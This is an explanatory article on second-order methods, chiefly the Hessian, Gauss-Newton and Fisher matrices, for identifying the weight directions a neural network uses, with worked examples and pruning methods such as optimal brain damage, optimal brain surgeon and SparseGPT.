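# Hessian and Fisher information methods for finding the weight directions a neural network uses

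## What makes a weight direction important

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The trained weights hold what the network has learned, but not in any obvious place. Some changes to them ruin the network, while others of the same size barely affect its behaviour. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to tell these changes apart using second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves as the weights change. The main tool is the Hessian matrix, a table of these second derivatives. The Fisher information matrix, a related matrix built from the network's predicted probabilities, is often used instead.

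Engineers first wanted a measure of importance so they could prune networks, which means deleting weights to make the networks smaller and faster. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs internally, want to use such a measure to find the parts of the weights that do the computing.

### Weights, loss and curvature

A network's P weights, written as one long list, form a vector θ, which is a point in P-dimensional space. Networks also group these same weights into matrices. A layer multiplies its list of incoming numbers, called activations, by a weight matrix W. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the long vector has no obvious division into parts.

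A *weight direction* is a vector in the space of all the network's weights, or in the smaller space of one matrix, along which the weights can move. Moving along a direction can change a single weight, or it can raise ten thousand weights a little while lowering ten thousand others in fixed proportion. The directions a network's computation uses may be combinations of this kind rather than single weights.

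The *loss* L(θ) is one number for how badly the network does on a set of examples, for instance the average squared gap between its output and the right answer. Its *gradient* g is a list of slopes, one per weight, each an ordinary derivative with the other weights held still. For a function of one variable, school calculus gives L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + L′(w)δ + ½L″(w)δ². With many weights the formula keeps its shape, and the change in loss from a step δ is

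ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The term gᵀδ multiplies each slope by the step in that weight and adds up the results. H is the Hessian, a P × P table whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to weights i and j. An off-diagonal entry measures how the slope for one weight changes when a different weight moves. The full formula is the second-order Taylor expansion, or *quadratic approximation*. *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of Grosse's lecture notes, states that as the step shrinks, the leftover error shrinks faster than the square of the step's length, which doesn't guarantee a small error for a step of any particular size.

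At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, so only ½δᵀHδ remains. Moving a distance t along a unit vector v then changes the loss by about ½t² vᵀHv, so vᵀHv is the curvature along v. If multiplying v by H only rescales it, so that Hv = λv, then v is an *eigenvector* of H, and its *eigenvalue* λ is the curvature in that direction. Because H is symmetric, it has P eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any step can be split into amounts c₁, …, c_P along them, and the predicted change in loss is ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λ_Pc_P²), with no cross terms. With two weights, the loss can be pictured as a valley in which the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue points up the wall and the other points along the floor.

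The drawback of the Hessian H is its size. Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* reports some 6.5 million entries in H for a digit-reading network with about 2,600 weights. A modern language model has billions of weights, so its Hessian is too large to write out.

### Three meanings of "important"

A weight direction can be important in the sense that a small move along it raises the loss. The Hessian of the training loss measures this effect.

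A weight direction can also be important because a small move along it changes the network's outputs, even if the average loss stays the same. This can happen when the network improves on one example and gets worse on another by the same amount. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the training loss with a *behavioural loss*, the average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖² over the data, where θ* is the network's actual weights. This loss does not depend on the correct answers. Both it and its gradient are zero at θ*, whether or not training had finished. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian of this loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small step changes behaviour most.

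Importance can also mean that the behaviour fails once the direction is removed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Removing a component is called *ablation*. Ablating a single weight means setting it to zero. Ablating a direction v of length one means subtracting the part of the weight vector θ that lies along v, which leaves θ − (vᵀθ)v.

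Necessity matters most for interpreting a network, because an account of how a network works is largely a list of which parts do what, and removing a part that does something should change the network's behavior. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues base their whole method on the converse, that if a network does not use some parameters on a given input, it should be possible to ablate them on that input, wholly or partly, without harm. Networks do not use all their parameters on every input. For example, a neuron that stays switched off passes nothing on, whatever its weights. Sensitivity to a small change in the weights is weaker evidence of necessity, because it describes how the network responds near its current weights and reveals little about what those weights contribute.

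The main reason to use curvature is that testing removals directly takes a lot of computation. Le Cun and colleagues defined a weight's importance as the rise in error when it is deleted. Deleting every weight in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the rise from second derivatives. The same estimate works for any unit eigenvector v of the Hessian. Removing the part of the weight vector θ that lies along v moves the weights a distance |vᵀθ|, so the predicted rise in error is ½λ(vᵀθ)², where λ is the curvature along v. Matveev and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a fixed one, kept only the part of the weights lying along the top few eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian, and counted how many eigenvectors they needed to recover the network's performance. Ranking directions by λ(vᵀθ)² instead of λ alone roughly halved the count.

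Curvature measures how sensitive the loss or the outputs are to small changes in the weights, and people use it to predict which directions are necessary. This works if the loss keeps its local shape all the way from the trained weights to the ablated ones.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network in which it fails has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. The target output is x, and the inputs are scaled so that x² averages one. The loss is then L = ½(ab − 1)².

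The slopes of the loss with respect to a and b are b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1), which are both zero whenever ab = 1. Its second derivatives are b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it, so at a = b = 1 the Hessian is H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. H maps (1, 1) to (2, 2), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. It maps (1, −1) to (0, 0), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. This fits what the network does, because raising both weights raises their product, while raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount nearly preserves it.

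There is an exact version of that trade. Multiply a by any positive number and divide b by the same number, and the function does not change at all. *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (2021) describes the same surface, apart from the factor of ½: its minima form the curve ab = 1, and the flat eigenvector at (1, 1) points along the tangent to that curve. (A reader who looks up the example in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) will find a non-zero eigenvalue of 4 at this point. The Hessian printed there gives 2.)

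Full-sized networks also have many ways to change their weights without changing the output. In a transformer's attention head, the unit that moves information between words, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so some changes to one can be offset by changes to the other. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, attribute most of the flat directions in fully connected networks to offsetting changes of this kind between layers. For an image classifier with 410,880 weights, their simplified linear model predicts only 900 directions of high curvature.

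A *degenerate direction* is one along which the weights can move without changing the function the network computes on the data. Some degenerate directions are straight lines. For example, if an input is always zero, its weight can take any value. In the two-weight network, the function stays the same along the curve ab = 1, and a straight step leaves that curve. If a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t, the product ab is 1 − t² and the loss is ½t⁴, whereas the quadratic approximation gives zero loss for every t. Along the steep direction, a = b = 1 + t, the loss is approximately 2t² for small t.

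| t | Flat direction, predicted loss | Flat direction, actual loss | Steep direction, predicted loss | Steep direction, actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Curvature predicts the effect of the small step very well. The step in the steep direction raises the loss about 360 times as much as the step in the flat direction. At t = −1, the two steps raise the loss equally, because the flat step reaches a = 0, b = 2, the steep step reaches a = b = 0, and both networks output zero for every input.

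Ablating a direction with exactly zero curvature can still badly damage the network. At (1, 1), curvature ranks the two directions correctly. The weight vector lies entirely along the steep direction, so ablating that direction raises the loss by 0.5 (the quadratic approximation predicts 2), while ablating the flat one changes nothing. Setting a = 2 and b = ½ gives the identical function, but the steep eigenvalue rises from 2 to 4.25 and the flat eigenvector becomes proportional to (2, −½). Most of the weight vector now lies along the flat direction. Removing that part leaves weights of about 0.24 and 0.94, whose product is 0.22, and the loss rises to 0.30.

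With b fixed, the loss is exactly quadratic in a, so at (1, 1) the quadratic approximation correctly predicts that deleting a raises the loss by 0.5. The same is true for b. Deleting both also raises the loss by 0.5, because once one weight is zero, the other no longer affects the loss. The sum of the separate increases (1) and the full quadratic approximation (2) both overestimate this.

Every free direction at a minimum gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues note, but a direction with a zero eigenvalue is not necessarily free, because third-order and higher terms may still change the loss. One can measure those terms by how fast the loss grows with distance along the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fits a power law to the behavioural loss. An exponent of 2 is the ordinary case, and a higher exponent means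 the quadratic term has vanished. Along the flat direction at (1, 1), the exponent is 4.

A path through weight space can matter to an interpreter even if moving along it doesn't change the loss. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved trained networks along flat directions, correcting after each step for the drift that the quadratic approximation misses. One set of networks had learned to remember three binary values by settling into one of eight fixed internal states. After a network had moved far enough, the fixed states had disappeared and its internal activity wandered within eight separate regions. It still did the task with nearly the same outputs, but used a different mechanism.

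### Testing by removal

Ablation, or switching off part of the network, is the usual way to check which of these methods finds directions that the network uses in its computation. It has pitfalls, and most of what researchers have learned about them comes from ablating whole components, such as attention heads, but the same reasoning applies to weight directions.

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each removal with the removal of a random set of the same size and type. They count only the extra loss of accuracy as evidence of necessity. They also found that passing this test does not tie a part to a particular task. With one of their two selection methods, ablating the heads and layers selected for a task reduced accuracy on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those selected for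 other tasks. These ablations replaced activations with zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary value, so they repeated the work with average activations, and their conclusions held.

An ablation can show that a component matters only if the model's score can fall. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the small language model GPT-2 scores 0.0% on an arithmetic task before any ablation, so removing components could not lower its score.

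A harmless removal is harder to interpret than a harmful one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components that stay dormant until the main component is removed, then take over its function. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent backup was active all along, counteracting the main component, and that removing the main component only removes what the backup was counteracting. On either account, a component can contribute to the intact network even if removing it has little effect.

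Weight directions with low curvature can still matter for some tasks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature directions, which a pruning method would discard, from a language model's weights. The model's logical reasoning held up and in some cases improved, but it became much worse at reciting memorized text, and also at arithmetic and recalling facts. They averaged curvature over a broad sample of text, and a direction that matters a great deal on a few inputs can have low average curvature.

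## Choosing the loss, the data and the curvature matrix

Merullo and colleagues removed directions that had low curvature for one loss, on one sample of text, under one way of computing curvature. Choosing a different loss, sample or method can change how the same directions rank.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

A network's weights affect the loss only through its outputs. Let z be the vector of outputs on an input x, and ℓ(z, y) the loss when the correct answer is y. The *Jacobian* J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight, so a small step δ in the weights changes the outputs by about Jδ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on this example with respect to the weights is Jᵀr, where r is the vector of derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For the squared error ½‖z − y‖², r is z − y, the network's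 error, so r is called the *residual*, even with other losses.

Both J and r depend on the weights, so differentiating Jᵀr gives two terms:

H = JᵀH_out J + Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ

with both terms averaged over the examples. H_out holds the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The first term is the *Gauss-Newton matrix* G, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the outputs as if they were linear in the weights. The other term holds the curvature of the network function itself, weighted by the residuals.

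In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the Jacobian is (bx, ax) and H_out is 1, so G = [[b², ab], [ab, a²]]. The residual term adds ab − 1 to each off-diagonal entry, which gives the 2ab − 1 of the full Hessian. At a minimum, ab = 1 and the two matrices are equal. Elsewhere, they can rank directions differently. At a = b = ½, G has curvature ½ along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1). This matches the network's behavior, since raising both weights changes their product, while raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount barely changes it. The Hessian has curvature −¼ along (1, 1) and ¾ along (1, −1), which correctly describes the loss but is a poor guide to which direction the network is using.

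The curvature of G along v is the average of (Jv)ᵀH_out(Jv), a weighted square of the change in the outputs. It is never negative if ℓ is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are.

G equals the Hessian when the outputs are linear in the weights or when every residual is zero. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the difference between the two matrices is at most β times the total size of the residuals, where β is an upper bound on the curvature of any one output. The printed statement squares the difference, but the proof bounds the difference itself. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for squared error and notes that the approximation has no setting to tune, so it becomes more accurate only when the residuals shrink.

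*Error whitening* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found Gauss-Newton steps to work better for training than Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian. So G may be more than a substitute for the Hessian that takes less computation, which is how textbooks usually present it.

### The Fisher matrix and its imitation

A classifier or language model outputs one number, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = e^{zᵢ}/Σⱼe^{zⱼ}. The *cross-entropy* loss is −log p_y, where y is the right answer, so the loss is small when the model gives y a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the residual p − e_y, where e_y is a vector with 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. The second derivative is H_out = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which does not contain y.

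To compute the *Fisher information matrix* F, one draws a label from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplies that gradient by its transpose, and averages over draws and inputs. In terms of the logits, each draw ŷ contributes (p − e_ŷ)(p − e_ŷ)ᵀ. The average over draws from p is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which equals H_out, so the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are identical for softmax with cross-entropy. They are also identical for squared error if one treats the output as the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance.

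F also measures how much a change in the weights changes the model's predictions, regardless of the right answers. For a small step δ in the weights, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is about ½δᵀFδ.

The *empirical Fisher* uses the dataset's label instead of one drawn from the model. Suppose a model with a single logit gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.99. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.01 if the label is "yes" and −0.99 if it is "no". The true Fisher weights the squared slopes by the model's probabilities, which gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, or p(1 − p). If the dataset's label is "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller.

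If a network predicts "yes" with 99% confidence on many examples, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher would agree over those examples if one label in a hundred were "no". But a network that has fitted its training set gets nearly all of its training examples right, so its empirical Fisher is close to zero. One wrong prediction at this confidence contributes as much to the empirical Fisher as 9,801 right ones, so the empirical Fisher mostly picks out directions that matter for the network's mistakes.

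The true Fisher has a milder form of this problem. At p = 0.9999 it is also about 0.0001, because a small step barely changes such a confident prediction, even if a large step would reverse it.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher is so common that some papers just call it the Fisher. (Confusingly, statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher.) Kunstner and colleagues examine two defences of the empirical Fisher.

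Formally, the empirical Fisher is a Gauss-Newton matrix if one treats the probability of the right answer, p, as the network's output. But the residual is then −1/p, which can never be zero, so a good fit no longer guarantees that the matrix is close to the Hessian.

The other defence is that the empirical and true Fisher converge at a minimum, because a good model's predictions match the data. This holds only if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data for its size to learn them. High accuracy doesn't show that the approximation is safe. Kunstner and colleagues fitted simple yes-or-no classifiers to 1,000 points from two clouds. When the clouds had the same shape, as the classifier assumes, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation at the minimum, and the classifier was right 73% of the time. When the shapes differed, the approximation was badly wrong, even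 though the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time.

These counterexamples are deliberately tiny and don't show how large the error is in practice. *Affect and Effect* (2026) found that the empirical Fisher came close to the true Fisher with about 500 samples on emotion recognition from brain recordings.

Sampling one label per example from the model's predictions takes the same backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) as the empirical Fisher, and gives an estimate of the Fisher that is correct on average. The usual reason for choosing the empirical Fisher, that it saves computation, is therefore weak. The empirical Fisher saves time only when compared with averaging over several sampled labels, as in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025). Using the model's most probable answer instead of a sampled label does not work, because under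 squared error the gradient at that answer is always zero.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tests how much the choice matters in practice. It uses elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old skills by penalizing changes to weights with high Fisher values. The method uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one number per weight. A network learned the ten image classes of CIFAR-10 as five successive tasks, with the penalty strength tuned separately for each version of the Fisher matrix.

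| How the Fisher diagonal was computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All classes, weighted by predicted probability | 84.91% | 972 s |
| The same, on only 500 examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per example | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Dataset label (empirical Fisher) | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Dataset labels, gradients summed over 128 examples before squaring | 83.38% | 667 s |
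| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

Any version is far better than none. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer examples if time is short. This is sensible, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 1.6-point gap between the exact and empirical versions is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference if the runs are independent. On an easier handwritten-digit benchmark, all five versions reached about 99%.

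The version of the Fisher that sums gradients before squaring them is probably the most widely used, because PyTorch returns only the summed gradient of a batch. Opposite gradients cancel in the sum, and the best penalty strength for this version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A penalty strength copied from another paper can therefore be badly wrong.

### A free estimate from the optimizer

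The Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient during training. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) propose using this average, which they call the "Squisher", in place of the Fisher diagonal.

The record comes from dataset labels, and Adam averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them. With labels sampled from the model, the cross terms between examples would average to zero, but with dataset labels they generally do not. The record also includes gradients from earlier weights, going back about 1,000 steps at Adam's default setting of 0.999. (The paper puts this at 10,000, but 1/(1 − 0.999) is 1,000.)

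Even so, the record did about as well as the empirical Fisher in six applications. After Li and colleagues pruned 75% of an image classifier's weights, accuracy was 63.9% using the record, 64.8% using the empirical Fisher and 58.8% with random pruning. Computing the empirical Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the application, while loading the record took less than a second. Li and colleagues did not compare the record with the true Fisher, so the results show only that it can replace the empirical Fisher, which is also a rough estimate.

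The record worked poorly without rescaling in a continual-learning test, where the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. It gave 61.5% accuracy, no better than no penalty, and rescaling raised this to 75.3%. The record is also less reliable for networks taken from earlier in training. When Li and colleagues merged several language models into one, using the most accurate checkpoints instead of the final ones lowered the record's score from 58.0% to 55.1% and raised the empirical Fisher's from 53.6% to 59.0%. Developers rarely publish the record, and since it has only one number per weight, it cannot be used to find directions that combine weights.

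### Replacing the training loss

The training loss works badly for a network that is not at a minimum. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CrispEdit* that most language models are not, because developers usually stop training before convergence to avoid overfitting. In such a network, the slope term gᵀδ is not zero, and it outweighs the curvature term for small enough steps. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, as it did at a = b = ½. Some parts of an unfinished network can also raise its loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition whose loss improves when researchers ablate certain parts.

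Their behavioural loss avoids these problems. Every residual is zero at the original weights, so the Hessian there is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix, which in this case is twice the average of JᵀJ. The method in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* relies on the same fact and doesn't write the matrix out. To multiply the matrix by a vector v, it computes Jv and then multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

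Ikram and colleagues, whose method edits facts in a language model while protecting its other abilities, start from the ordinary loss and subtract its tangent at the original outputs z₀. The result is a *Bregman divergence*:

D = ℓ(z, y) − ℓ(z₀, y) − ∇ℓ(z₀, y)ᵀ(z − z₀)

The gradient of D with respect to the weights is Jᵀ(∇ℓ(z, y) − ∇ℓ(z₀, y)), which is zero at the original weights whether or not training has converged. The residual term of the Hessian contains the same bracketed difference, so it is also zero there, and the Hessian reduces to G = JᵀH_out J. The quadratic approximation of D is therefore ½δᵀGδ.

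The two repairs are closely related. For squared error, D is ½‖z − z₀‖², which is half the behavioural loss. For cross-entropy, the label cancels and D is the KL divergence from the original predictions to the new ones. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues suggest KL as the behavioural loss for language models, and with that choice the two repairs give the same matrix.

Ikram and colleagues compared G with the full Hessian on a network small enough that they could compute both. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained it on pictures of clothing while blocking weight changes along directions where the digit loss had high curvature. Using G preserved digit accuracy almost as well as using the Hessian. This is encouraging, but the network was 99% accurate on the digits before retraining, and the small residuals at that accuracy should make the two matrices similar anyway.

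One still has to choose how to measure changes in the outputs. In *Complete-SVD*, Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) write the options as the average of JᵀKJ, here with J taken with respect to one layer's outputs. K is the identity for squared distance between logits, diag(p) − ppᵀ for the true Fisher, and (p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀ for the empirical Fisher. To compress language models, they combined such matrices with K-FAC, which approximates a layer's curvature from two smaller matrices.

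In one test, the compressed layers of the language model Llama 3-8B were cut to 70% of their size, with curvature measured on Wikipedia text. The true Fisher gave a perplexity of 16.0 on Wikipedia text and squared distance gave 16.8. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) On the Penn Treebank, a different collection of text, squared distance was much better, at 123.7 against 172.7. This may be because the Fisher gives almost no weight to words the model considers unlikely in the Wikipedia text, and some of those words are likely elsewhere. A method based on the empirical Fisher scored 19.4 on Wikipedia and 253.5 on the Penn Treebank, though it also estimates its matrices differently. The true Fisher kept slightly higher accuracy than squared distance on question-answering and reasoning tests.

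With squared distance as the loss, computing the curvature matrix exactly for one sequence of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 66 million backward passes in Llama 2-7B, the model with the smaller vocabulary. Kalle and colleagues estimate the matrix with 64 passes per sequence, using random combinations of the outputs, and the estimate is correct on average.

### Importance depends on the data

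Each of these matrices is an average over inputs, so it measures importance only on those inputs. Suppose a direction has curvature 1 on one input in ten thousand and zero on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.0001, the same as that of a direction with curvature 0.0001 on every input, though the two have very different effects.

The choice of data affects what a compressed model keeps. Kalle and colleagues made two compressed versions of Llama 2-7B, each with its compressed layers cut to 80% of their original size. They measured curvature on Wikipedia text for one version and on C4, a collection of web pages, for the other. The Wikipedia version had a perplexity of 7.5 on Wikipedia and 15.2 on C4, while the C4 version had 9.9 and 11.6. Each version had lower perplexity than the other on the kind of text used to measure its curvature.

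This dependence is useful for studying a particular behaviour. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) computes the empirical Fisher diagonal on examples of slow, deliberate reasoning, so a high value marks a weight whose change would probably disturb that reasoning. The true Fisher needs no labels, which leaves more freedom in choosing inputs. A broad sample need not be large, since 100 samples were enough to preserve most of a model's general abilities in Ikram and colleagues' editing tests.

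For language models, one also has to choose which positions in the text to include when measuring curvature. Ikram and colleagues measured curvature on new facts so that later edits would not erase them, and found that including the prompt worked better than using only the answer. They do not know why, but suspect the cause is K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent.

### Which matrix for which question

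| Question about a small step | Matrix | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it raise the training loss? | Hessian of the training loss | Too large to write out for big networks | Away from a minimum, the slope matters too and curvature can be negative; gains on some examples hide losses on others |
| Does it change the predicted probabilities? | True Fisher, equal to Gauss-Newton for softmax with cross-entropy | One backward pass per example with a sampled label; one per possible answer if exact | Close to zero where the model is very confident |
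| Does it change the raw outputs? | Average of JᵀJ, from the squared-distance behavioural loss | One backward pass per output if exact; 64 per sequence with random combinations in *Complete-SVD* | Counts changes to answers the model would almost never give |
| Does it affect the fit to the dataset's labels, especially where the model is wrong? | Empirical Fisher | One backward pass per example | Nearly vanishes on well-fitted data |
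| Which single weights are roughly the most sensitive, if there is no time to compute a Fisher? | Adam's squared-gradient record | Almost none, if someone saved it | Wrong scale; unreliable early in training; cannot show combinations of weights |

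## Scoring single weights by the cost of removing them

Le Cun and colleagues estimated how much the error would rise if a weight were deleted, and called this estimate the weight's *saliency*. Later pruning methods, including those now used on language models, differ mainly in how much of the curvature matrix they keep and whether they adjust the remaining weights.

### Optimal brain damage

Deleting weight i means taking the step δᵢ = −wᵢ. For any set of deletions, the quadratic approximation is

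ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Le Cun and colleagues simplified this with three assumptions. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the first sum vanishes. They also assumed that the Hessian is diagonal, so the last sum vanishes and the cost of deleting several weights is the total of their separate costs. Finally, they assumed that the loss is close enough to quadratic for the formula to hold when a weight is set to zero. Each weight then has a saliency of ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². They named the method *optimal brain damage*. The older *magnitude pruning*, which deletes the smallest weights first, gives the same ranking only if every weight has the same curvature.

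Computing the diagonal of H takes about as long as computing the gradient. On a single example, the second derivative for the weight from unit j to unit i is (∂²L/∂aᵢ²)xⱼ², where xⱼ is the activation of unit j and aᵢ is the total input to unit i. A backward pass much like the one for the gradient computes ∂²L/∂aᵢ².

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on their digit-reading network, which had about 2,600 weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same chart. The sum of the saliencies predicted the error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in performance on the training or test set.

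They also scored the weights of an earlier network with 10,000 weights, found large groups that seemed expendable, and removed its second-to-last layer entirely. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before, so whether it needed that layer depends on the measure of error.

### Optimal brain surgeon

The diagonal Hessian is the weakest of the three assumptions. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork reported that every Hessian they examined had many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, *optimal brain surgeon*, uses the whole matrix. When it deletes a weight, it also changes all the others to make up for the loss, a step called *compensation*.

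To delete weight q as cheaply as possible, one looks for the step δ that minimizes ½δᵀHδ subject to δ_q = −w_q. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ = −μe_q, where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. So δ = −μH⁻¹e_q, and the constraint then requires μ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. The best step and its cost are

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

saliency = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

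This score uses 1/[H⁻¹]_qq where optimal brain damage uses H_qq. The new term is the curvature along weight q when the other weights can adjust, and it is never larger than H_qq. The two scores are equal if H is diagonal.

A unit that computes a weighted sum of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 can have the Hessian H = [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]]. The two inputs carry nearly the same information. If the weights are w = (1, 0.9), optimal brain damage estimates that removing the second weight increases the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.9² = 0.81. Optimal brain surgeon also adjusts the first weight, from 1 to 1.81, which lowers the estimated increase to 0.81/(2 × 2.63) = 0.154, where 2.63 is the value of each diagonal entry of H⁻¹. The unit's original output was x₁ + 0.9x₂, and 1.81x₁ is the closest approximation that uses only x₁.

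The scores for single weights do not add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing both weights raises the loss by ½wᵀHw = 3.43, but the two diagonal scores, 1 and 0.81, total 1.81. The separate Optimal Brain Surgeon scores, 0.19 and 0.154, total even less, but they give the right total if one recomputes them after each deletion. Deleting the second weight raises the loss by 0.154 and changes the first weight to 1.81. Deleting the first weight then raises the loss by 3.28 instead of 0.19, because the second weight can no longer replace it, and the two increases total 3.43.

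The error can also go the other way, when two weights each have a high saliency but together contribute very little. With w = (1, −0.9), each weight has the same scores as before, but deleting both raises the loss by only 0.19 because their contributions nearly cancel. The loss in this example is exactly quadratic, so none of this comes from higher-order terms.

The practical difficulty is computing H⁻¹. Hassibi and Stork start from a small multiple of the identity matrix and add one training example at a time, using a formula that updates the inverse directly. This works only if they drop the residual term of the Hessian, so their matrix is the Gauss-Newton matrix. They defend dropping it even late in pruning, when the network makes noticeable errors. They argue that the aim by then is to stay close to what the current network does, so one can imagine targets that match its present outputs.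 This is much the same idea as the behavioural loss.

One test of optimal brain surgeon used a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, with zero error. Magnitude pruning, optimal brain damage and optimal brain surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by optimal brain surgeon could still do the task without retraining. After the other two deletions, further training could not bring the error back to zero. When the network was trained from other initial weights, the two simpler methods sometimes selected the correct weight, while optimal brain surgeon always did.

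The next test used the three MONK's problems, a benchmark of small classification tasks. Optimal brain surgeon matched the accuracy of the best networks from an earlier competition with 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39. The largest test was NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English. Pruning and retraining reduced it from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and lowered its test error from 5,259 to 4,701. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later found that optimal brain surgeon could lower test error even after training had stopped at the best point on validation data, while optimal brain damage could not.

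These networks are tiny by modern standards. A network with nine weights has almost none it can lose, so choosing the right weight to remove matters more than it would in a large network. Even for the NETtalk network, the full inverse Hessian has about 31 million entries.

### One layer at a time

To make the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula usable on language models, *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) measures how deleting a weight affects the output of its layer rather than the whole network's loss. If W is the layer's weight matrix and the columns of X are the layer's inputs on some sample text, the pruned matrix Ŵ should keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small.

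Changing one row of W by δ produces an error of δᵀXXᵀδ, so the curvature matrix is XXᵀ. (Strictly, the Hessian is 2XXᵀ (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *OBS-Diff*), but the factor of 2 does not affect the ranking.) The entry in row j and column k of XXᵀ is the product of inputs j and k, summed over the sample. Since the layer is linear, the error is exactly quadratic, and the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula gives the exact error from deleting one weight and adjusting the others to compensate. The matrix needs no labels or gradients, and it is the same for every row of W. However, it counts every error in the layer's output equally, whether or not later layers use that part of the output.

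Different rows lose different weights, so after the first few deletions each row would need its own inverse Hessian. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights further right to compensate for each deletion. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses, which cuts the computation by a factor equal to the width of the layer. SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete one block of 128 columns at a time, using the Optimal Brain Surgeon score.

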